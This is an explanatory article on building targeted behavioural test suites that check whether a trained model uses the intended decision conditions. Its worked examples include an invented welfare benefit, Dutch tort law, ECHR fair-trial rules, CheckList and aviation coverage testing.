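# Targeted behavioural test suites: checking whether a trained model uses the intended conditions

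## Why high accuracy does not show that a model uses the right conditions

On the usual kind of test, a machine-learning model can give the right answer nearly every time and still ignore some of the conditions that should decide it. A targeted behavioural test suite checks for this with small sets of test cases, each of which tests whether the model's answers depend on one particular condition in the way that experts say they should.

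The problem is easiest to see in a trained classifier, a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a few labels, such as "entitled" or "not entitled". The description is made up of features, which are single recorded facts like a person's age. Developers collect cases whose correct labels they already have, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels, so nobody writes the classifier's rule by hand. The developers keep some cases out of training, and the percentage of these that the classifier then labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. When the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases and are selected in the same way, they form an ordinary test set.

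Held-out accuracy is a good estimate of how often the classifier will be right on further cases of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about which rule the classifier follows. The intended rule combines all the conditions that experts say should decide the answer, in the way they specify. A rival rule gives the same answers as the intended rule on most ordinary cases. A model that follows a rival rule loses accuracy only on cases where the two rules disagree, and an ordinary test set may contain very few of them.

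Looking inside a model seldom settles which rule it follows. Many models are black boxes, meaning that outsiders can observe only their inputs and outputs. Even someone with full access to a neural network finds a large set of numbers (about 800 in the smallest network described below, billions in a current language model), and usually no single number represents a condition.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rival rules shortcuts. In a toy example, they trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position,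 not shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no number of further test pictures with the same layout could distinguish them. Similarly, a classifier that correctly labels cows in photographs of grassland may fail on a cow at the beach.

### The welfare-benefit task

Legal decisions are a good test case because a court or an office has to justify a decision as well as get it right. With this in mind, Trevor Bench-Capon asked in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993) whether a neural network could learn to decide legal cases from past decisions alone. He tested this on an invented welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. He invented the benefit because there is nothing to compare the network's rule with in a real area of law where nobody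 can state the rule completely.

A claimant must meet six conditions to receive the benefit. The table lists them from easiest to hardest for a neural network, in the order that Steging, Renooij and colleagues give in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*.

| Condition | Requirement | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | The claimant is the patient's spouse | One yes/no feature that must be "yes" |
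| Absence | The claimant is not absent from the UK | One yes/no feature that must be "no" |
| Resources | The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital | One number with one cut-off |
| Contributions | The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years | Five yes/no features, any four of which are enough |
| Age | The claimant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man | One number with a cut-off that depends on sex |
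| Distance | The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, and 50 miles or more for an out-patient | One number whose effect reverses with the type of patient |

The last two are hard because the meaning of one feature depends on another. Sex matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64, because anyone younger fails the age condition and anyone older passes it. A model that applied the women's cut-off to everybody would be wrong only about men in that age range. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half the claimants are men, these men make up about 2.5% of claimants, so the data contain few cases that could teach the model the difference.

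The distance condition is harder to learn. Suppose half the patients are in-patients. Then half of the claimants who live 10 miles away pass, as do half of those who live 90 miles away. Distance alone therefore carries no information about who qualifies, and neither does the type of patient, but the two together do. This kind of relation is called an exclusive or (XOR), and a learner that selects features one at a time, by how well each predicts the outcome, will select neither.

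The six conditions depend on twelve features: age, sex, the five contribution years, whether the claimant is the patient's spouse, absence from the UK, capital, type of patient, and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 features with no effect on entitlement to see whether noise would harm the result. Each case had 64 features and one correct label.

### The 1993 experiment

Bench-Capon wrote a program that generated 2,400 training cases. Half of them met all six conditions. The other 1,200 included 200 cases designed to fail each condition. To make a case fail the spouse condition, for example, the program made the claimant someone other than the spouse and filled in everything else at random, so the claimant might also be too young or too rich. Data like these, in which a rejected case may fail several conditions at once, are mixed-failure data.

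He trained three neural networks on these cases. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, joined by links of adjustable strength, and outputs a number between 0 (not entitled) and 1 (entitled). His networks had one, two and three hidden (intermediate) layers. He then tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. The network with one hidden layer labelled 99.25% correctly, the one with two 98.90%, and the one with three 98.75%. He thought such accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

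To find out how the networks treated the age condition, he built a different set of cases in which every claimant met the other five conditions. Age ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, once for men and once for women. Plotting the output against age gives a response curve, a graph of the model's output against one feature with everything else held fixed. The correct curve stays at 0 up to pensionable age and then jumps to 1.

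For the networks with one and two hidden layers, the output barely changed with age and stayed near 1 for both men and women. A five-year-old who met the other conditions would therefore have been entitled to a pensioner's benefit. Only the network with three hidden layers responded to age, but its output rose at far too low an age, and the gap between men and women was 15 years instead of five. This network was also the least accurate of the three, so accuracy did not indicate which network was soundest. For distance and type of patient, all three networks gave a flat line near 1, which means they treated the distance condition as always met.

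### How four conditions earn 99%

Bench-Capon used a count to show how a network can miss a third of the rule and still be right 99% of the time. The count assumed 1,200 ineligible cases, with 200 designed to fail each of the six conditions, and an even chance that each case would also fail any other condition. It considered a rule that checks some of the conditions and assumes that the rest are met.

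A rule that checks only the spouse condition rejects the 200 cases aimed at that condition. It also rejects half of the other 1,000, which happen to fail the same condition, for a total of 700. A rule that checks two conditions rejects the 400 cases aimed at them. The first condition also rejects half of the remaining 800, and the second rejects half of the 400 still left, for a total of 1,000. A rule that checks three conditions rejects 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125.

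A rule that checks only four of the six conditions rejects the 800 cases designed to fail one of those four. The 400 cases designed to fail one of the two missing conditions each have a one-half chance of passing each check, so the rule wrongly accepts 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 of them. It accepts all 1,200 eligible cases, since they meet every condition. The rule is therefore right on 2,375 of 2,400 cases, which Bench-Capon gives as 98.95%, very close to what his networks achieved.

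The same arithmetic applies to any number of conditions. The last column of the following table shows what each rule would score on single-failure data, in which every rejected case fails exactly one condition, so a rule that ignores that condition has no other failure to detect.

| Conditions the rule checks | Ineligible cases wrongly accepted, mixed-failure data | Accuracy, mixed-failure data | Accuracy, single-failure data |
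|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a rule checks *k* of six conditions, and each ineligible case is designed to fail one condition but also fails each of the others with probability *q*. The rule then wrongly accepts a share (1 − *k*/6) × (1 − *q*)^*k* of the ineligible cases. The first factor falls by 1/6 with each condition learned. The second shrinks geometrically, which is why an incomplete rule can score near 100%. In single-failure data, *q* is zero and the second factor equals 1, so the rule wrongly accepts one sixth of the ineligible cases for each condition it doesn't check.

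Bench-Capon tested his explanation on that second kind of data. His three networks, which had scored 99% on the ordinary test set, scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half of those cases were eligible, as in his other sets, a rule that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83.3%. All three networks scored lower, so they had probably learned the remaining four conditions imperfectly too.

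The count's assumption of an even chance is a simplification that understates how well an incomplete rule can score. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), which reproduced the main result with modern software, lists a range of values for every feature. Under those ranges, a claimant with random contributions passes the contributions condition only 3 times in 16, and one with random capital passes the resources condition about 3 times in 10. The chance of passing the four easier conditions by luck is then 3/16 × 3/10 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 1.4%, compared with 6.25% under Bench-Capon's assumption. A rule that applied those four conditions perfectly would wrongly accept about six people instead of 25 and score 99.8%. Even a rule that checked only contributions, capital and marriage would reach 99.3%, slightly above the best of the 1993 networks.

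### Why one condition hides another

A model can reach high accuracy without using every condition because ineligible claimants usually fail several at once. Steging and colleagues put the average at 4.1 of the six conditions. Correctly rejecting a claimant who is too young does not show that a model uses age, because that claimant has usually also paid too few contributions or has too much capital, and a model that uses only contributions and capital would reject them too.

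The training cases came from the same program as the test cases, so they also include few that would reveal a missing condition. By Bench-Capon's count, once a network has learned the four easier conditions, only about 25 of its 2,400 training cases still contradict its rule. That leaves about 12 or 13 cases for learning each of the two missing conditions, which are the most complicated in form, and every case also has 52 irrelevant features. It would be surprising if the networks had learned these conditions well. Testing on more held-out cases from the same program would only have measured the 99% accuracy more precisely, without exposing the missing conditions.

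Bench-Capon wrote that his count "proves little", because it depends on assumptions about how the unmet conditions are spread over the cases, and perhaps on the details of the network. When he retrained his networks on cases that failed exactly one condition, the response curves came much closer to the intended ones. Steging and colleagues also acknowledge that equal shares of failures may not be realistic.

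Bench-Capon thought that people tend to claim benefits only when they have some chance of success. If so, rejected claims in a real benefits office's data would fail on one or two conditions, often narrowly, and would look more like single-failure data. But this assumes that claimants understand the conditions, and he did not regard the argument as conclusive. Developers who hope to learn the conditions from the data also can't tell which kind of data they have, because they would need to know the conditions already. The experiment does not show how often models drop conditions in practice. It does show that a model can drop two of six conditions and still have accuracy near 99%, so the accuracy figure can't be used to detect the omission.

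In a 2012 commentary, Verheij recounts a critic's objection to the invented task. The critic complained that networks trained on cases generated from rules can at best reproduce a doctrine that somebody has already written down, and so have little to do with legal reasoning. The objection is fair for legal reasoning, which also has to cope with new circumstances and landmark precedents. But when the question is whether a model uses the right conditions, we can detect the omission only because the rule is written down. Verheij concludes from the paper that rules which match past decisions need not be the rules that produced them.

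### The same failure in current models

Conditions also occur together in real-world data. In March 2026 Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues published a study of models that predict a tumour's molecular markers from microscope images, using samples from more than 8,000 patients with four types of cancer. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a model for mutations in the BRAF gene may rely on microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that often accompanies them. Its predictions become unreliable when the two do not occur together. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within one subgroup at a time, such as only the tumours with microsatellite instability. The difference matters for treatment because the two markers call for different drugs. In their replies in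 Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the researchers add that models built on TITAN, a recent system pretrained on 330,000 slides, showed the same weakness.

A rival rule may not use the main input at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that cannot process images on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this without the X-rays, so a high score on that test does not show that a model uses them. Nor does the result show that the image-reading models ignore them. More careful test construction can keep such rules from scoring well. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 newly built visual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without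 them.

### Dedicated test sets and test suites

Bench-Capon's cases for the age curve already avoid this problem. Every claimant in that set meets the other five conditions, so the correct answer depends only on age and sex. A model that ignores the age condition therefore accepts everyone and is wrong about every claimant below pensionable age.

Steging and colleagues turned this device into a general method in their 2021 paper. A dedicated test set is a set of cases built so that one chosen condition alone decides the correct answer. A model can therefore do well on it only if its answers follow that condition. They compare the idea to unit testing in software development, where programmers check one component at a time on inputs with known correct outputs. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on a black box, but someone must be able to state the conditions. A test suite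 is the collection of dedicated test sets for one model and one task. A complete suite for the welfare benefit would have at least six, one for each condition.

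## Writing down the conditions to be tested

A dedicated test set contains cases that may never have occurred, so the tester can't take the correct answers from past decisions. The tester has to get the intended rule from experts and write it down precisely enough that any two people applying it to the same case would reach the same answer.

To specify the conditions precisely, the tester needs to write down the range of values each feature can take, how the conditions combine, and any exceptions. The tester also needs to note which features appear in more than one condition, because changing such a feature to test one condition may affect another.

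Even the welfare benefit rule is stated inconsistently. The prose version allows capital of no more than £3,000, so someone with exactly £3,000 qualifies. The logical formula that Steging and colleagues print with it requires capital below £3,000, so the same person fails. Randomly generated claimants will almost never have exactly that amount, but a tester checking the cut-off would try it early. Ages also range from 0 to 100 regardless of the other features, so the data can include married five-year-olds, and the experts should decide whether such cases belong in a test.

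### Starting from a statute: Dutch tort law

Two articles of the Dutch civil code, 6:162 and 6:163, determine when a person must pay for damage they have caused. Steging and colleagues turned these articles into ten yes/no features and five conditions that must all hold. They built on Verheij's analysis in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* (2017).

| Condition | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Causation | The act caused the damage |
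| Imputability | The act was the person's fault, or the law or common opinion makes them answerable for it |
| Unlawfulness | The act broke an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, or it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification |
| Damage | Someone suffered damage |
| Purpose | The act violated no statutory duty, or it violated one that exists to prevent this kind of damage |

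The purpose condition works as an exception. In Verheij's example, a dentist loses business to an unlicensed competitor. The dentist can't recover the loss on the ground that the competitor had no licence, because licensing exists to protect patients, not other dentists.

Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 different cases, and in 112 of them there is a duty to pay. With so few cases, a tester can settle many questions by counting. One feature, the violation of a statutory duty, appears in both the unlawfulness and the purpose conditions. A test set for unlawfulness has to keep the other four conditions satisfied, so it can't include cases where someone violated a statutory duty that had some other purpose. Of the 224 cases that satisfy causation, damage and imputability, 56 fail the purpose condition, which leaves 168 for the test set.

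Read literally, the statute lets a justification excuse all three kinds of unlawful act. Dutch legal doctrine often limits the excuse to violations of rights and statutory duties, on the view that justified conduct doesn't breach proper social conduct at all. The formula follows the doctrine and gives a duty to pay in 112 cases. The literal text gives one in only 70, so a tester who used it would mark 42 answers wrong for a model that had learned the doctrine.

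### Starting from experts: the right to a fair trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and most of the detail is in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, used the court's guides for lawyers and help from an expert on the court to arrange that detail as a tree. The tree has the verdict at the top and five issues below it: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the application is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the applicant was presumed innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of defence.

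They divided each issue into smaller questions until a lawyer who knew the case could answer each one with confidence. The questions at the bottom, such as whether the applicant had free access to an interpreter, are called base factors, and the intermediate steps are called abstract factors. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) uses a version with 32 base factors, 14 abstract factors and the five issues. Each step has a short formula that refers only to the items directly below it, so an expert can check one step without considering the whole tree.

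Collenette and colleagues also tested the tree itself, which is worth doing before using such an account to judge a model. They recorded the base factors of 40 real cases by hand, and the tree gave the court's result in all but one. They traced the error to one factor about government delays, which they had recorded wrongly. That factor is easy to get wrong because the question asks whether the government caused unreasonable delays, but the program counts the factor as present when it did not. A tester can avoid this mistake by wording every question so that "yes" satisfies the condition.

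The result probably overstates somewhat how well the tree performs, because Collenette and colleagues took its factors from published judgments. They themselves object that machine-learning systems take their facts from judgments, which judges write to justify a decision they have already made.

Conditions are sometimes weighed against each other rather than joined by "and". In US trade-secret law, courts weigh considerations such as how carefully the owner guarded the information and how easily others could duplicate it, and no single one is essential. Precedents settle some of the conflicts. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, which Collenette and colleagues cite, the owner's security measures outweighed the ease of duplication. In such a field, the specification should record which combinations of considerations outweigh others. The tester can then limit tests that isolate a consideration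 to cases where the experts agree that it decides the outcome.

### When there is no rule: a list of capabilities

Nobody can write down a complete rule for when a sentence expresses a positive opinion. For tasks like this, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a method that replaces conditions with capabilities, which are general skills that the task requires. The tester draws up a table with capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns, then tries to fill each cell.

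"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" suggests starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, order in time, negation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, working out who did what to whom, and simple logic. The tester then decides what each capability means for the task. For example, a model might have to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. To test order in time, the tester can pair a question about eating before 10pm with one about eating after 10pm, which the model should treat as different. To test logic, the tester can check that swapping the two questions leaves the answer unchanged.

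The list helped by itself in a small experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who gave 18 people two hours to test a model of this kind. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those who received short descriptions of the capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs. Adding a tool for generating cases raised the averages only to 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs. The unaided group did not test negation or order in time. Each group had only six people, and they rated their own bugs, although a new rater later arrived at nearly the same totals.

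A capability is a looser standard than a condition. A model that fails on negation has a definite fault, but no set of capabilities specifies a complete rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list as a starting point. When they tried the method with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model, the team added its own capabilities, including recognising opinions that depend on an unstated expectation, as when a customer writes that there was no air conditioning.

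### The list of rival rules

A tester can label any case using only the intended rule, but choosing which cases to include also requires a list of rival rules that the model might plausibly have learned instead. Each rival should come with at least one case on which it and the intended rule disagree. If no such case exists within the permitted ranges, the two rules are equivalent for this task.

Testers can look for rivals in the training data. If they have the data, they can count which conditions tend to fail together and calculate how well a rule would score if it skipped some of them, as Bench-Capon did. Otherwise, they have to reason from how the data was collected. Knowing the layout of Geirhos and colleagues' star and moon pictures, for example, would have been enough to put position on the list.

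Errors by earlier models are another source of conditions to test. Steging and colleagues describe several learning programs that used the welfare-benefit data and failed in different ways. Bench-Capon's networks missed age and distance. A rule-learning program by Johnston and Governatori (2003) reached high accuracy with rules that left out contributions. Another, by Možina and colleagues (2005), also had most trouble with contributions, and its final rules put the distance cut-off slightly in the wrong place. A list of conditions based only on the networks' errors would have omitted contributions.

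The tester can also write down a simpler version of each condition that would be easier for a model to learn. The table lists rival rules for the welfare benefit, some drawn from earlier models' errors and some from simplifying a condition. In every case, the claimant meets the conditions not mentioned.

| Rival rule | Reason to suspect it | Cases that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore age | Two of Bench-Capon's three networks nearly did | Claimants under 60 |
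| Treat 60 as pensionable age for everyone | One cut-off is simpler than two | Men aged 60 to 64 |
| Ignore distance | All three networks did | Claimants 50 miles or more from an in-patient, or less than 50 from an out-patient |
| Ignore contributions | Johnston and Governatori's rules did | Claimants who paid in fewer than four years |
| Require all five contributions | "All" is simpler than "any four" | Claimants who paid in exactly four years |
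| Use a slightly wrong distance cut-off | Možina and colleagues' rules did | Distances just above and below 50 miles |
| Use an irrelevant feature | The networks gave two of them more weight than sex or distance | Pairs of claimants who differ only in that feature |

In language tasks, a natural alternative to using the intended conditions is to react to emotional words and ignore the grammar around them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a sentiment model based on BERT, an early language model. It was right on 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences with a negation, but failed on 84.8% of simple sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Presumably most of the ordinary sentences contained other clues to the answer.

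### Vague terms, disagreement and missing answers

Some terms have what lawyers call open texture, which means that no definition can settle in advance every case to which they might apply. The UK's Theft Act 1968 defines theft and then defines the main expressions it uses to do so, such as "dishonestly" and "property". As Collenette and colleagues point out, those definitions contain further terms that need interpreting, and the courts eventually have to interpret the terms that the statute leaves undefined. "Proper social conduct" in Dutch tort law is just as open. In a 1965 case about an open cellar hatch, the Dutch Supreme Court listed four considerations for judges to assess on the facts, including the probability of harm and the difficulty of taking precautions.

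The tort-law specification treats a breach of proper social conduct, which is a vague term, as a single yes/no feature. Somebody else must decide whether a breach occurred, so the suite doesn't test that judgement. If the model instead reads a description of the events, it must make the judgement itself, and the tester should include only clear cases. For example, one US court held that a trade secret was not "readily ascertainable" when more than 2,000 hours of work had failed to reproduce it fully. A tester could include a secret that took 5,000 hours to reproduce and one that took an afternoon, and leave out the cases in between. The results then apply only to clear cases, and the tester should report that limit with the score.

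Experts also disagree about particular cases. In the European Court of Human Rights, Chambers of seven judges decide by majority vote. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, trained the same kind of model on the court's cases using nine methods of settling the labels. One method counted a violation if any judge had voted for one, another averaged the votes, and a third kept only unanimous decisions. For one case, the average predicted score for a violation was 0.93 under the first method and 0.02 under the third. The models were weak, with the best method averaging 23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the main test set had only 34 cases. Better models might show a smaller gap, but each method would still rest on an assumption that nobody can verify.

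A tester should therefore record how the experts split, not only the majority view. Leaving disputed cases out of the scored tests does less harm than leaving them out of training data, because a dedicated test set doesn't have to represent all cases. The disputed cases can go into a separate, unscored set to show which side's answer the model tends to give.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, use "label indeterminacy" for situations in which the correct labels for some past cases are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves an arbitrary choice or an assumption that nobody can check. They studied predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered. Models trained with different estimates of the unknown labels performed about equally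 well on patients whose labels were known, but sometimes made drastically different predictions for the other patients, a difference that accuracy on the known labels would not reveal.

Steging and Zbiegień find the same problem in law. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court, and if the parties settle, nobody learns how the court would have ruled. The outcome is unknown because the event never took place, which is a different problem from the older dispute about whether the law always has one right answer. The tester should drop such cases. Invented cases avoid the problem when a written rule defines the correct answer, as it does for a benefit, but they don't help with medical recovery, where no rule determines the outcome.

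Steging and colleagues note that a case that counted as a violation twenty years ago might not count as one today. The specification therefore needs a date, and the tester should check old decisions against the current rule before using them as labels.

Conditions that experts apply without stating them are harder to handle, because the tester doesn't know which cases they affect. Asking experts about mistakes can reveal them. In the experiment by Možina and colleagues, which used an invented benefit with a known rule, an expert explained only the cases that the program had got wrong, and six explanations were enough to produce very accurate rules. A real field will probably need many more. A tester can do the same with a draft specification by applying it to real and invented cases, showing the experts the answers, and asking them to explain any they reject. If an explanation reveals a missing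 condition, the tester adds it and relabels the cases it affects.

### When the experts' account is wrong

The suite can be no better than the experts' account. If the account is wrong, a model that shares the error passes, and one that has learned the correct rule fails. Steging and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of the rule in their experiments, and they concede that a program applying the rule directly would then outperform the neural networks. The method therefore seems to work best when people know the rule well enough to program it, which is also when they have the least need for a trained model.

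A tester doesn't need the complete rule, which weakens this second point. To test the age condition, the tester needs only to know that condition and to have some claimants who clearly qualify in every other respect.

Other people can check and dispute a written account, which is the reply to the main objection. Mistakes in the published specifications show how this works. The text of the tort-law papers swaps two names, calling the formula for imputability "unlawfulness" and the formula for unlawfulness "imputability". Readers can find the swap by comparing the formulas with Verheij's definitions. They can also tell from the number of cases that the swap did not affect the tests, since the set that Steging and colleagues call "Unlawfulness" has 168 cases, the correct number for that condition.

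The Article 6 papers also disagree with each other. In Collenette and colleagues' tree, an application that satisfies all five issues leads to a finding of no violation, while Steging and colleagues label the same result "violation". Swapping the two labels makes no difference to a network trained and tested on the generated cases, but a tester who added real judgments to that suite would have labelled every one backwards. Readers can find both mistakes by comparing the published formulas, whereas a similar mistake in one expert's unwritten judgement would be much harder to notice.

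## Choosing cases that isolate one condition

After writing down the conditions and the likely rival rules, the tester has to choose the cases. Steging and colleagues describe a method with three steps. The tester measures the model's ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough, then designs a dedicated test set for each condition of interest, and finally compares the model's answers on those sets with the correct ones. They concede that the method doesn't specify how to construct the sets, but their own experiments follow a clear procedure:

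1. Choose one condition and list every feature it depends on.
2. Give the other features values that satisfy all the other conditions.
3. Vary the features of the chosen condition over their permitted range.
4. Label each case by checking the chosen condition, which now decides the answer alone.

To test the age condition, Steging and colleagues generated 40,000 claimants who all met the other five conditions. The set has 1,000 claimants of each sex at each of 20 ages, spaced five years apart. They report that 42.5% of the claimants are eligible, which fits ages from 5 to 100, because women qualify at nine of those ages and men at eight. The claimants in each group differ in their other features, within the limits set by the other conditions. This variety is useful because a model might respond correctly to age when a claimant has no capital, but wrongly when the capital is close to the limit.

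### What makes a case informative

A correct answer counts against a rival rule only if the rival would have given a different answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the intended rule's answer for case *x*, *r*(*x*) the answer of a rival rule *r*, and *D*(*r*) the set of cases where *r*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*). A suite needs at least one case from *D*(*r*) for each rival on the tester's list. A single case can belong to several of these sets, so the suite may need fewer cases than there are rivals.

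When a rule requires all its conditions to hold, the procedure for isolating one of them follows from this principle. For example, the rival rule that ignores age accepts everyone who meets the other five conditions, while the intended rule accepts the same people except those below pensionable age. The two rules therefore disagree only about claimants who meet every condition except age.

Only eligible claimants can reveal that a rival rule is too strict. A rule that requires all five contributions, for example, rejects some people who qualify. If a suite contained only ineligible claimants, that rule would get a perfect score, and so would a model that rejects everybody.

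### Seven cases, and a standard from aviation

A presentation by Steging (2022) includes an example claimant who is 84, is married to the patient, is not absent from the UK, and has £1,569 in capital. She paid contributions in four of the five years and lives 74 miles from the hospital, which her husband attends as an out-patient. She meets all six conditions. Changing one fact at a time produces six more claimants, each of whom fails exactly one condition.

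| Case | Change to the first claimant | Condition that fails | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Entitled |
| 2 | She is not the patient's spouse | Spouse | Not entitled |
| 3 | She is absent from the UK | Absence | Not entitled |
| 4 | She has £5,000 | Resources | Not entitled |
| 5 | She paid in only three years | Contributions | Not entitled |
| 6 | She is 40 | Age | Not entitled |
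| 7 | She lives 20 miles away | Distance | Not entitled |

These seven cases show whether each condition can change the model's answer. A model that ignores capital, for example, accepts the fourth claimant.

Engineers check aircraft software in the same way. Modified condition/decision coverage, a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program, requires tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The guidance that US regulators used in 2001 required this coverage only for the most critical category of airborne software. In the NASA publication *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) work out the tests that each kind of decision needs. For *n* conditions joined by "and", the minimum is *n* + 1 tests: one in which every condition holds, and one for each condition in which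 only that condition fails. With six conditions, this gives the seven cases in the table.

Testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2^*n* tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne programs with more than 36 conditions in a single decision. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while the *n* + 1 pattern needs 37 tests.

A weaker standard, which only requires each condition and the outcome to take both values, lets rival rules through. Suppose a program should check "A or B", and an engineer tests it once with both true and once with both false. These tests meet the standard, but a program that checked only A, only B, or "A and B" would also pass them. Testing with A alone true, B alone true and neither true separates all four programs.

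Rules with several levels, such as the tree for Article 6, need extra care. In an example from the tutorial, a program first works out "B or C" and then also requires D. Three tests can satisfy the standard for each step but never show that C affects the final answer, because D is false in the only test where C is true. The tester of a black box sees only the final answer, so the other conditions in every case must be set so that the chosen factor can affect that answer.

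Because aviation engineers can read the program, they can also use coverage analysis to find parts that no test has exercised, including functions that nobody asked for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *Autonomous Systems* explains that the measure doesn't suit neural networks because their behaviour depends on connections formed from data, not on written decisions. The tester of a black box can apply the pattern only to the experts' rule. The seven cases exercise every condition in that rule, but they would not expose a condition that the model had added, such as rejecting everyone over 90.

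### When two features decide together

Seven cases are also too few to test the conditions that the experts did write down. The table tests the distance condition with one pair of claimants, both married to out-patients, at distances of 74 and 20 miles. A model that requires a distance of at least 50 miles for every claimant gets both right without using the type of patient.

Distance has opposite effects for in-patients and out-patients, so the tester needs both near cases (less than 50 miles) and far cases (50 miles or more) for each type of patient. The table shows the answers that four rival rules give for claimants who meet the other five conditions.

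| Case | Correct answer | "Always yes" | "Near" | "In-patient" | "In-patient or far" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient, 20 miles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In-patient, 80 miles | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Out-patient, 20 miles | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Out-patient, 80 miles | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Number right | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The intended rule here is met when exactly one of two features, "in-patient" and "far", is true. Two yes/no features give four possible cases and allow 16 different rules. Six of these rules use one feature or none, and each gets exactly two of the four cases right. Four other rules, including "in-patient or far", get three right. Each of those four fails on a different case, so leaving any one case out of the test suite would let one of them pass.

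The aviation standard is slightly more lenient. Hayhurst and colleagues note that any three of the four cases satisfy it for an exclusive or, but that one set of three can't distinguish an exclusive or from an ordinary "or". They suggest that engineers consider ruling out that set, which for the benefit would be the one without the in-patient at 80 miles. The fourth case takes almost no effort to add, so a tester has little reason to omit it.

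The contributions condition combines five features, and a single change tests it just as poorly. The fifth claimant in the earlier table shows that one particular missing year can matter, but a model might use only that year. There are only 32 possible contribution records, so the suite can include them all. If the tester assumes that an extra contribution never counts against a claimant, 15 records are enough. The five with exactly four paid years should pass, and the ten with exactly three should fail. Every other record either adds a year to one that passes or removes years from one that fails.

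### Cases on either side of a cut-off

For age and sex, the useful ages lie around the two cut-offs.

| Age | Woman | Man | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | No | No | The cut-off is below 60, or the model ignores age |
| 60 | Yes | No | For the woman, a cut-off above 60; for the man, a cut-off of 60 or less |
| 64 | Yes | No | For the woman, a cut-off above 64; for the man, a cut-off below 65 |
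| 65 | Yes | Yes | The cut-off is above 65 |

If a model uses one cut-off for each sex and ages are whole numbers, the four answers for women aged 59 and 60 and men aged 64 and 65 determine both cut-offs exactly. The other four help detect models that don't switch cleanly from "no" to "yes", and make it easier to see whether a model applies one cut-off to everyone.

The published test set can't locate the cut-offs this precisely because its ages go up in steps of five. Any women's cut-off from 56 to 60 would give the same answers on every claimant in it. The rule "60 for everyone" differs from the intended rule on only one of the set's 40 combinations, a man of 60. The set works well for testing whether a model uses age at all, which was its main purpose, but a tester who suspects that a model uses 60 for everyone needs more men between 60 and 64.

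Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing any numerical limit with three values: one just below it, the limit itself, and one just above it. In their example, a program should respond when altitude is greater than 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy the formal standard, but a program with almost any other limit between those values would also pass them. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 confirm that the program uses the right limit. For the welfare benefit, this means testing capital of £2,999, £3,000 and £3,001, and distances of 49, 50 and 51 miles for each type of patient. The experts must settle whether exactly £3,000 qualifies before the tester can label that case.

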